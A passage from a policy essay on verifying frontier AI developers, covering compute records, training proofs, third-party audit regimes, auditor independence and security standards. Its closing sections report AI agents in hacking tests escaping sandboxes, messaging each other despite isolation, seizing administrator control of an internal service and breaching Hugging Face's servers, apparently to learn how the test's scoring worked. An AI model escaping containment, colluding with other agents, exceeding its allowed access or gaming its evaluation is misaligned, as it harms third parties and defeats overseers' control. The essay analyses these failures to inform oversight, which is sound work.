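Employees may know that a report is false, and they can disclose it without any new technology. SB 53 forbids retaliation against workers who disclose serious dangers or breaches of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The protection covers only staff responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who schedules training runs or an accountant who pays for them is more likely to know the compute figure but may not be covered. California's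 general whistleblower law, however, protects any employee who reports illegal conduct. Chaudhry wanted Commerce to open its own confidential channel for AI workers. A whistleblower can reveal deliberate fraud that records would miss, but a regulator can't rely on one coming forward.

The most ambitious proposals would make Tarn prove how it trained the model. During training, Tarn would save a copy of the weights every hour, along with the data and settings used since the last copy. It would give the regulator a digital fingerprint of each copy as it was saved, so that Tarn could not rewrite the record later. An inspector would then pick some hours at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next copy.

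A 90-day run lasts 2,160 hours. If Tarn had falsified a tenth of them, an inspector who reran 30 hours chosen at random would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false hour. The reruns would cost around $3 million at Tarn's price for chips, or 1.4% of the cost of the full run. Chips don't always give the same result twice, so the inspector would have to allow small differences without leaving room for fraud.

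This would catch Tarn if it left half the training of Tarn-3 out of the record, because the weights would jump from one copy to the next. It would not reveal a second model Tarn had never mentioned. To address this, Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to match every fingerprint to a declared run. The scheme needs secure chips and a reliable list of where they are, and it is still a research proposal.

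### Surveillance and trade secrets

Better checks let governments and cloud companies learn more about what people do with computers. How much this affects privacy depends on whom the rules cover. Reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations concern a few companies that spend more than $100 million on a single model. Identity checks affect far more people, since a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking everyone, including somebody who only wants to host a website. Records of when and from where those customers log in could also be useful to a government for purposes unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such policies to protect privacy. The 2026 rule on overseas data centres is closer to that advice than the 2024 identity checks were, although a customer renting 750 chips, at perhaps $13 million a year, is still much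 smaller than the largest AI companies.

Companies worry more about trade secrets. If a rival learned how much compute Tarn-3 took and how many tokens it trained on, the rival could estimate the model's size with the formula C ≈ 6ND. Advance notice of a training run could also reveal Tarn's plans for its next product. A government that gathered this information from every leading developer, along with details of how they protect their weights, would have a file that foreign spies would want to steal. Commerce acknowledged in 2024 that the information was extremely sensitive and asked the public for advice on how to store it.

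Confidentiality rules partly address this objection. The Defense Production Act restricts disclosure of what companies report. California lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish if they explain the omissions and keep the full versions for five years. A regulator could also accept a range instead of an exact figure, because to apply a threshold it needs to know only whether a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

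A range is harder to check, though, because an inspector can confirm it only with the detailed records that the company hoped to keep private. One possible solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. Tarn could in principle prove that it had trained a model in a declared number of steps while keeping the weights and data secret. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, built such a system for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Checking a proof took a fraction of a second, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each training step. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 40,000 times as many parameters, so for now, to verify a frontier training run, a regulator has to see some of the developer's secrets or trust somebody else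 who has.

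## Third-party audits of AI developers

A third-party auditor examines a developer's confidential information so that governments and the public can get reliable findings without seeing it themselves. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified person examining an organisation's records, technology and conduct to find out whether its claims are true or whether it meets a standard. For frontier AI, they also require that the auditor be independent of the company and have access to information it keeps private.

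An evaluation is narrower than an audit. A laboratory that measures how well Tarn-3 can break into computer networks learns something about one model. An auditor might repeat that test, but would also ask whether Tarn ran all the tests it had promised and what it did about the results. A certification is a declaration that a product or company meets a standard, usually for a fixed period, and it may rest on a thorough audit or on very little checking. In an inspection, an official uses legal powers to enter and look. Tarn can usually choose its auditor but not its inspector, and the auditor sees only what a contract or statute allows.

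### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. The first is deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using a model to write malware. The second is unintended behaviour, which ranges from deleting a user's files to escaping the developer's control. The third is information security, which covers sabotage and the theft of weights or customer data. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", covers harm that arises from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out this fourth category.

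To test the list, they checked it against the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The four categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or caused no great harm. They leave out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills as they hand tasks over to machines, because they want audits to focus on harm traceable to a company's decisions.

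They also want the auditor to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. Tarn's public chatbot might be well controlled while a version made for one large customer has hardly any safeguards. Or Tarn might guard its public service closely but leave the weights on a poorly protected research server, where a thief could take them and run the model without the safeguards. The auditor therefore has to look at the company's computing hardware and how its managers make decisions, as well as its models. Records of how Tarn used its chips are especially useful, because an unexplained gap could come from careless bookkeeping or an undisclosed training run.

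How much an auditor can learn depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can send the model prompts and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Auditors also need versions of the model with the safeguards removed, to learn what would happen if they failed.

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from corporate takeovers, in which a small team reads a rival's confidential papers in a closed room and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict. They also think an auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company withholds something without a good reason.

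### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how much of it relies on the company's unverified claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this.

| Level | Typical length and cost | What the auditor still takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says about itself | A few early examples exist |
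| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027 |

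The costs are rough guesses, and the dates for the upper two levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. In the same paper, they called level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible with the methods of the time. They recommend at least level 1 for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models among the first level 1 audits. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models.

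The level measures confidence in the findings, so an auditor could reach level 3 and conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible. The biggest step is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 or below, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but would probably fail to detect that a company was lying.

An auditor could not check a general claim that Tarn protects the weights of Tarn-3 against theft, because measures that stop a dishonest employee might not stop a foreign intelligence service. Tarn could make the claim more exact by stating that the weights exist in two data centres, only 40 named employees can copy them, and any attempt to move them sets off an alarm. A single failure could be enough for someone to steal the weights, since a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

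At level 1, the auditor reads Tarn's security policy, interviews the head of security and receives a signed statement that the claim is true. This could expose an obvious gap, such as a policy that never mentions backups. But the auditor has to trust that Tarn follows the policy and that no other copies exist.

A level 2 auditor spends months gathering direct evidence. It samples the access records and finds that 65 accounts can copy the weights, because nobody closed the accounts of people who changed jobs. It also hires specialists to try to steal a dummy file, and the alarm fails to go off. The auditor still can't vouch for servers outside its sample, and it will probably be fooled if a manager has edited the access records.

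At level 3, the auditor may examine any system and watches continuously. It discovers a third copy a week after researchers made it for an experiment. Tarn would find it hard to hide anything large, but might succeed if somebody had tampered with the monitoring software or with the chips before they reached the data centre.

Level 4 is for readers, perhaps a rival government, who assume that Tarn will cheat if it can. Several teams with no ties to each other check logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. They visit at short notice, offer rewards to whistleblowers and take some of the hardware apart to look for tampering. Governments would probably have to take part, and the result could support a treaty. Even then, the auditors would be vouching only for Tarn's defences against known kinds of attack, and a thief might invent a new kind.

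A level 1 audit would cost Tarn at most 0.3% of the $216 million it spent on chips for Tarn-3, and a $1 million level 2 audit would cost about 0.5%. Few frontier developers could plausibly say they can't afford such audits.

### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to the National Law Review. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Under the text published by the Illinois General Assembly, every large frontier developer must hire an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

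The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither Tarn nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. Tarn may choose and pay the auditor, so long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. The Act has no licensing scheme for auditors and doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client.

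Tarn must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes. To protect its secrets, Tarn may require the auditor to read these versions on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether Tarn has "substantially complied" with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material departures. It also assesses Tarn's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for them have real authority. The report must explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

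Within 30 days of receiving the report, Tarn has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act provides for sending the state only the redacted copy, although the National Law Review's summary of the Act describes the full report going to the state. Another clause exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, but the audit provisions give the state no clear way to obtain one.

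The Act sets a deadline for publishing the report but none for finishing it. An audit doesn't have to come before a release, so it doesn't hold up releases. The audit covers the section of the Act on frameworks and disclosure, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. So an auditor would check that Tarn has a process for identifying and responding to incidents, but wouldn't necessarily check that Tarn had reported each one to the state.

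A more serious weakness is that Tarn writes much of the standard it is audited against. Its framework has to describe how it secures unreleased weights, but the Act doesn't specify how secure they must be. If Tarn promises very little and does what it promised, the auditor will have to report that it complied.

According to another National Law Review summary, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, including for skipping the audit or breaking the company's own framework. A first fine could therefore cost no more than a level 2 audit. A company that skips an audit may be hurt more by customers and investors finding out than by the fine.

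### California licenses the auditors

Two California laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 2029 only auditors on it may sell or carry out audits of AI controls needed to comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, called independent verification organisations, for auditors that can demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

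Mondaq's account of the two laws describes stricter independence rules than those in Illinois. An auditor may not take on an audit if any financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not review its own earlier work. Any of its staff who had material responsibility at Tarn for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before working on it. Auditors must keep their reports and evidence for ten years. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

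Developers have one legal reason to volunteer for an audit, which is that it could help them defend a lawsuit. If somebody sues Tarn over harm caused by Tarn-3, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Tarn could cite the audit as evidence that it took care, though a judge might give it little weight. This seems a sensible compromise, because a guaranteed defence would tempt companies to buy the cheapest audit that qualified.

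Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26, signed on 18 September, brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two deadlines for opening the register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked in the order for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether verification organisations should work on site at frontier companies and check their safety frameworks and risk assessments.

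An Illinois audit would not automatically fall under the Californian rules, because those apply to audits of compliance with California's own laws. But the same few organisations will probably do both kinds of audit, and a developer in Illinois could treat a place on the Californian register as a sign that an auditor is competent. In Europe, developers that sign the EU's code of practice agree to independent evaluations of their models if they can find qualified evaluators. Brundage and colleagues note that Meta and the Chinese companies had not signed by January 2026.

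### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord with four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team test whether that monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. An analysis in the National Law Review points out that the accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't define who counts as independent, specify what auditors should test or require the companies to publish the results.

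After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, as CNA (2026) reported. By the same day, they are to announce a process for putting controls in place, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for their board committees to meet by then.

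On this timetable, companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but it would later be judging its own work. Still, if the companies keep to the dates, they will all have external auditors a year before Illinois requires them.

Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Campaigners for regulation call that an unacceptable risk, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, is one of the organisations that want compulsory audits for every frontier developer. Proposals before Congress include continuous independent evaluation of frontier models.

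Two companies have promised closer scrutiny than the accord provides for. The news agency ANI reported that on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. California requested recommendations on the idea six days later. But the milestones that CNA reported in December do not mention embedded evaluators, and the Illinois Act doesn't require them. The value of the pledges will depend on the contracts, particularly on what the evaluators may see, whether they may publish it and who can dismiss them.

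An evaluator who works at Tarn every day could notice a new internal model or a disabled alarm within hours, sooner than an annual auditor or outsiders who arrive after an accident, as they did after the breach of Hugging Face. But evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. American bank supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. Rotating evaluators regularly would help, as would having a manager outside the company read their notes.

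### Who pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on whether companies' auditors tell the truth comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new audit system, while the rest stayed under the existing one.

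Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, instead of letting the plants choose, and paid the auditors a flat fee from a central fund. Engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants, in what the researchers called back-checks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The back-checks found that 59% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while auditors under the old system had reported only 7%. A suspicious number of those auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Those who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. Plants audited under the new system also cut their pollution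 by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. It also involved small local auditors and an easily measured pollutant. An audit firm with a global reputation might behave better. But the auditors in Gujarat were tempted to please their clients, who could hire someone else the next year if they disliked a report, and Illinois leaves that temptation in place. Its ban on paying for a particular result would not have helped much in Gujarat, because the temptation exists even without a bribe.

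Bond ratings offer a natural experiment that isolates the effect of who pays. In the early 1970s the rating agency Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while its competitor Standard & Poor's charged investors. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. When Standard & Poor's began charging the companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

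Payment doesn't always compromise an auditor's judgment, however. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that when American companies were in financial distress, auditors that earned large consulting fees from them were no less likely to warn that they might fail. The researchers thought that fear of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. AI auditors face less of that pressure so far, because they have no long record to protect and courts have not settled what counts as a careful audit.

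Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund and a levy on the industry. They don't choose between them, but they want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. Insurers are an attractive option because they lose money if they underestimate a risk, though some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies. A levy looks closer to what worked in Gujarat. If the industry's revenue were $100 billion, a 0.1% levy on it would raise $100 million, enough for 100 level 2 audits at $1 million each.

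A state could combine the levy with California's register. It would draw Tarn's auditor by lot from the registered organisations with the right skills, pay it a fixed fee and keep it for several years so it could learn how Tarn works. Tarn could object to an auditor with ties to a competitor but could not dismiss one for a harsh report.

### Who checks the auditor

Financial auditing shows why auditors also need oversight. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding enormous debts. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to their clients and by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of listed companies.

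The board's inspectors still found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those reviewed in 2024. These figures overstate the problem, because the board deliberately picks many risky audits, and an auditor with too little evidence may still reach the right conclusion.

Inspecting auditors seems to improve their work. For years, some governments refused to let the American board inspect auditors in their countries. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies listed on American stock exchanges whose auditors the board could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious weaknesses in a company's controls and to warn that the company might fail. This comparison is less reliable than a randomised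 experiment because the countries differed in other ways, but it agrees with the results of the back-checks in Gujarat.

The collapse of the German payments company Wirecard in 2020 shows what can happen when an auditor relies on its client's documents. Wirecard claimed to hold €1.9 billion that did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years its auditor, EY, did not ask a Singapore bank directly about money supposedly held there, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. On the scale used by Brundage and colleagues, EY, a famous auditor, had provided something close to level 1 assurance on Wirecard's most important asset, while investors had assumed much more.

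Brundage and colleagues want governments to authorise a similar non-profit body for AI that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. They also favour requiring the lead auditor to sign, a requirement they say has improved financial audits. Illinois already requires this. California can investigate auditors who break its rules, but neither state has a programme to repeat a sample of audits.

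An AI audit would be harder to repeat than a chimney measurement. Tarn might change the model before a second auditor arrived, and the two auditors might disagree because one was better at prompting. But if Tarn kept a frozen copy of the model and its access records, the second auditor could recount the 65 accounts or rerun a test under the same conditions. The first auditor would have a reason to be careful, since it wouldn't know which parts the second would check.

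### Too few people who can do the work

Assigning auditors at random works only if there are enough of them to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff.

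This shortage makes the usual independence rules awkward to apply. Financial auditors commonly treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An organisation whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It would need other work to stay under the limit, and consulting for the same companies would create another conflict of interest.

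Many of the people who understand frontier models best used to work for frontier developers, and some still hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. Under their proposal, other members of the audit team could hold shares if they disclosed them, and recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. This brings in scarce knowledge but makes the audit somewhat less independent, and a lead auditor who led in name only could sign whatever a conflicted specialist had written.

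They also propose training academic researchers as part-time auditors and accrediting people by speciality, so that a large accounting firm could run an audit while small teams tested biological or cyber risks. Information security is the easiest part to staff, because companies already hire outside specialists to attack their networks. Auditors would therefore be easier to find for the claim about Tarn's weights than for a claim about what Tarn-3 might do if misused.

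Fear of lawsuits could shrink the supply of auditors further. A small non-profit could sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest models if publishing a damaging report might get it sued by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They don't want a blanket exemption, which could leave nobody liable when an audit misses something important.

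### What the auditor measures against

New York City has already tried to create an audit market by law. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers using certain hiring software to have it independently audited each year for racial and sex bias and to post the results. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires for job applicants.

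Anywhere from none to most of those employers may have been breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own software does. An outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer ignored the law or concluded that it didn't apply, a problem the researchers called "null compliance". The city did not resolve the question. New York's State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

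Almost every impact ratio in the published audits was above 0.8, the point below which American regulators often suspect discrimination. The ratio compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. But an employer with a bad result could avoid publishing it by dropping the software or deciding that the law didn't cover it, so the published audits can't show how common bias was.

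Illinois leaves companies less room for this. Its compute and revenue thresholds are much clearer than "substantially assists", although developers still report their own compute. A large developer must also publish its audit within 30 days whatever the result, so it can't withhold an unfavorable one. It can still dispute a draft with the auditor. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors at that stage, but would keep a record of the changes they requested.

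New York told auditors what to calculate, but it didn't set a ratio that software had to reach, and employers could keep using software that scored poorly. Auditors of frontier AI developers have even less guidance, because companies' frameworks are often vague about how well their safeguards must work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1. It covers matters such as an evaluator's independence, its access and what it must disclose, but doesn't specify how safe a model should be.

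Detailed technical rules would soon go out of date, and companies would learn to satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want durable goals and methods that are revised often. They mention a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk and private bodies to work out how to stay below it, but this depends on risk estimates that are still unreliable. Security is a more promising place to start, because a standard can specify a type of attacker and an auditor can hire people to imitate one. The auditor could then test whether Tarn's defences would stop that attacker, instead of reporting that Tarn had followed its own policy.

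## Standards for secure development

A standard for secure development sets out how a developer should protect and contain a model while building and testing it, which gives an auditor something to measure the company against besides its own promises. An outsider, or an employee with legitimate access, might steal the weights or tamper with the model or its training data, perhaps to plant a hidden instruction that makes the model misbehave later. The model might also get out of its test environment and do damage elsewhere.

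An inspector can check many of these protections without knowing what the model can do. A thief could copy Tarn-3's two terabytes of weights over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection in about 27 minutes. If Tarn capped the connection at one megabyte per second, the copying would take 23 days, giving the security team much more time to notice. An inspector can test the cap by trying to exceed it.

It is harder to know whether a protection is strong enough, because that depends on how badly someone wants the weights and, for containment, on how good the model is at breaking out. A test environment that contains this year's model may not contain next year's. This is one reason to impose precautions at a compute threshold and relax them only after testing, as Heim and Koessler suggest.

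### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
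| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a dishonest insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's hackers on a routine operation | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states' hackers on a top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report identifies 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A law could require one of the levels, such as SL3 before training starts. Tarn would probably fail that requirement because 65 accounts have access to its weights, and any of the unneeded ones might belong to a dishonest insider.

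No company can easily reach SL5 alone, because attackers may have methods that the public won't learn about for years. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt at a standard for that level. They want security standards that preserve researchers' productivity, which matters because people tend to look for ways around controls that slow their work.

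A thief might want a company's training methods as well as its model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation, so a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge needed to make similar ones.

### NIST's profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as SP 800-218A. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required NIST to write it as a companion to the agency's general framework for secure software. NIST intends it for companies that make models, companies that build products on them, and buyers.

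The general framework has four groups of practices: preparing the organisation, protecting the software, producing secure software and responding to vulnerabilities. The AI profile adds to these. For example, developers should protect weights against unauthorised access and changes, and check training data for tampering before using it. The profile covers development and evaluation but not the operation of finished systems.

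Following the profile is voluntary, and it doesn't specify which attackers a company should be able to stop. Two developers could both follow it and end up with very different levels of protection.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. A voluntary code of practice explains what this means. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code applies to a model's entire lifecycle and includes measures such as multi-factor authentication and limits on account sharing. Developers that sign it must state which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. The code treats a model that tries to copy itself or sabotage its developer as a kind of insider, and lists sandboxes (closed-off computing environments)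 as one defence. A model is exempt from the security commitments if anyone can already download a more capable one.

California and New York, like Illinois, let large developers decide how well to protect unreleased weights, as long as they publish a description of their protections. Federal safety standards are among the leading proposals in Congress, though the Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers had not agreed on what a final law should include.

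In late August 2026 the European Commission used its new powers to ask leading developers about their security. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission wanted evidence of how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect their physical infrastructure. It also asked what access they give outside evaluators, whether they act on the recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission sent separate questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

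Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). None of the reported questions is directly about how a developer contains a model during testing. This omission is surprising because containment had failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer.

### The breach of Hugging Face

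In the July tests that led to the breach, OpenAI ran its models in sandboxes as agents, which plan and act on their own using software tools. To measure the models' full hacking ability, it also turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products.

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a few systems belonging to other organisations' customers. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for some of it.

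Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the hacking evaluation, but the people on call advised that the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared internal service. They shut the service down, rebuilt it with tighter controls and restarted the evaluations on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

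The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An earlier team had seen part of the problem, but no one had stopped the tests in response.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after another internal alert, and announced this publicly on 21 July.

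Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had been struggling with tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

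METR took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. METR did not examine how OpenAI had responded to the warnings. The public account of those failures therefore comes from OpenAI, which hired advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

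Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both told the Commission before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also mentions a hacking incident involving Meta's models. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, and that it wants developers to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

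### What a standard would have caught

Nobody stole OpenAI's weights, so a standard that covered only theft would not have applied to the breach. RAND's higher security levels might still have helped, because a network closed tightly enough to stop a spy from removing weights is also harder for a model to escape.

NIST's framework recommends that developers separate and protect their development environments and look for the root causes of vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had looked thoroughly for the root cause in early July, it might have discovered, before restarting the tests, how much the agents were communicating. But the framework doesn't specify when a developer must stop an evaluation.

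The EU code mentions sandboxes, which OpenAI had, so an inspector with a checklist could have visited in June and found nothing missing. A more demanding inspector would have asked whether the sandboxes could contain these particular models, and what staff were supposed to do if one escaped. It is also unclear how far the code applies to a research model that a company never plans to sell.

A standard would probably have done more if it had required developers to halt a test whenever a model bypassed its containment, and to restart only after someone outside the team had established the cause. That rule would have given OpenAI grounds to stop in late May, about six weeks before the attack. It would still have depended on the staff who saw the problem reporting it.

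OpenAI has since adopted something similar. It aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitoring using what it learned from this one.

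Anthropic's failures may have been easier to prevent. The news agency Anadolu reported that the evaluations, which went back to April, were misconfigured. If so, a standard could have required Anthropic to check before each test that the test environment could not reach outside computers.

Rules that apply only after release would have missed all these cases. Developers test for dangerous abilities before release, often with safeguards turned off, so a law that requires such tests also increases the need for good containment. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An inspector who examined only the product would have seen a much safer system than the one in the laboratory.

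Even a rule that began with formal testing would have started too late to cover the first signs of trouble at OpenAI, which appeared during training. The Kill Switch Act's exclusion for structured testing leaves a similar gap. A compute trigger can cover training because it applies before training starts.

### Checklists and performance tests

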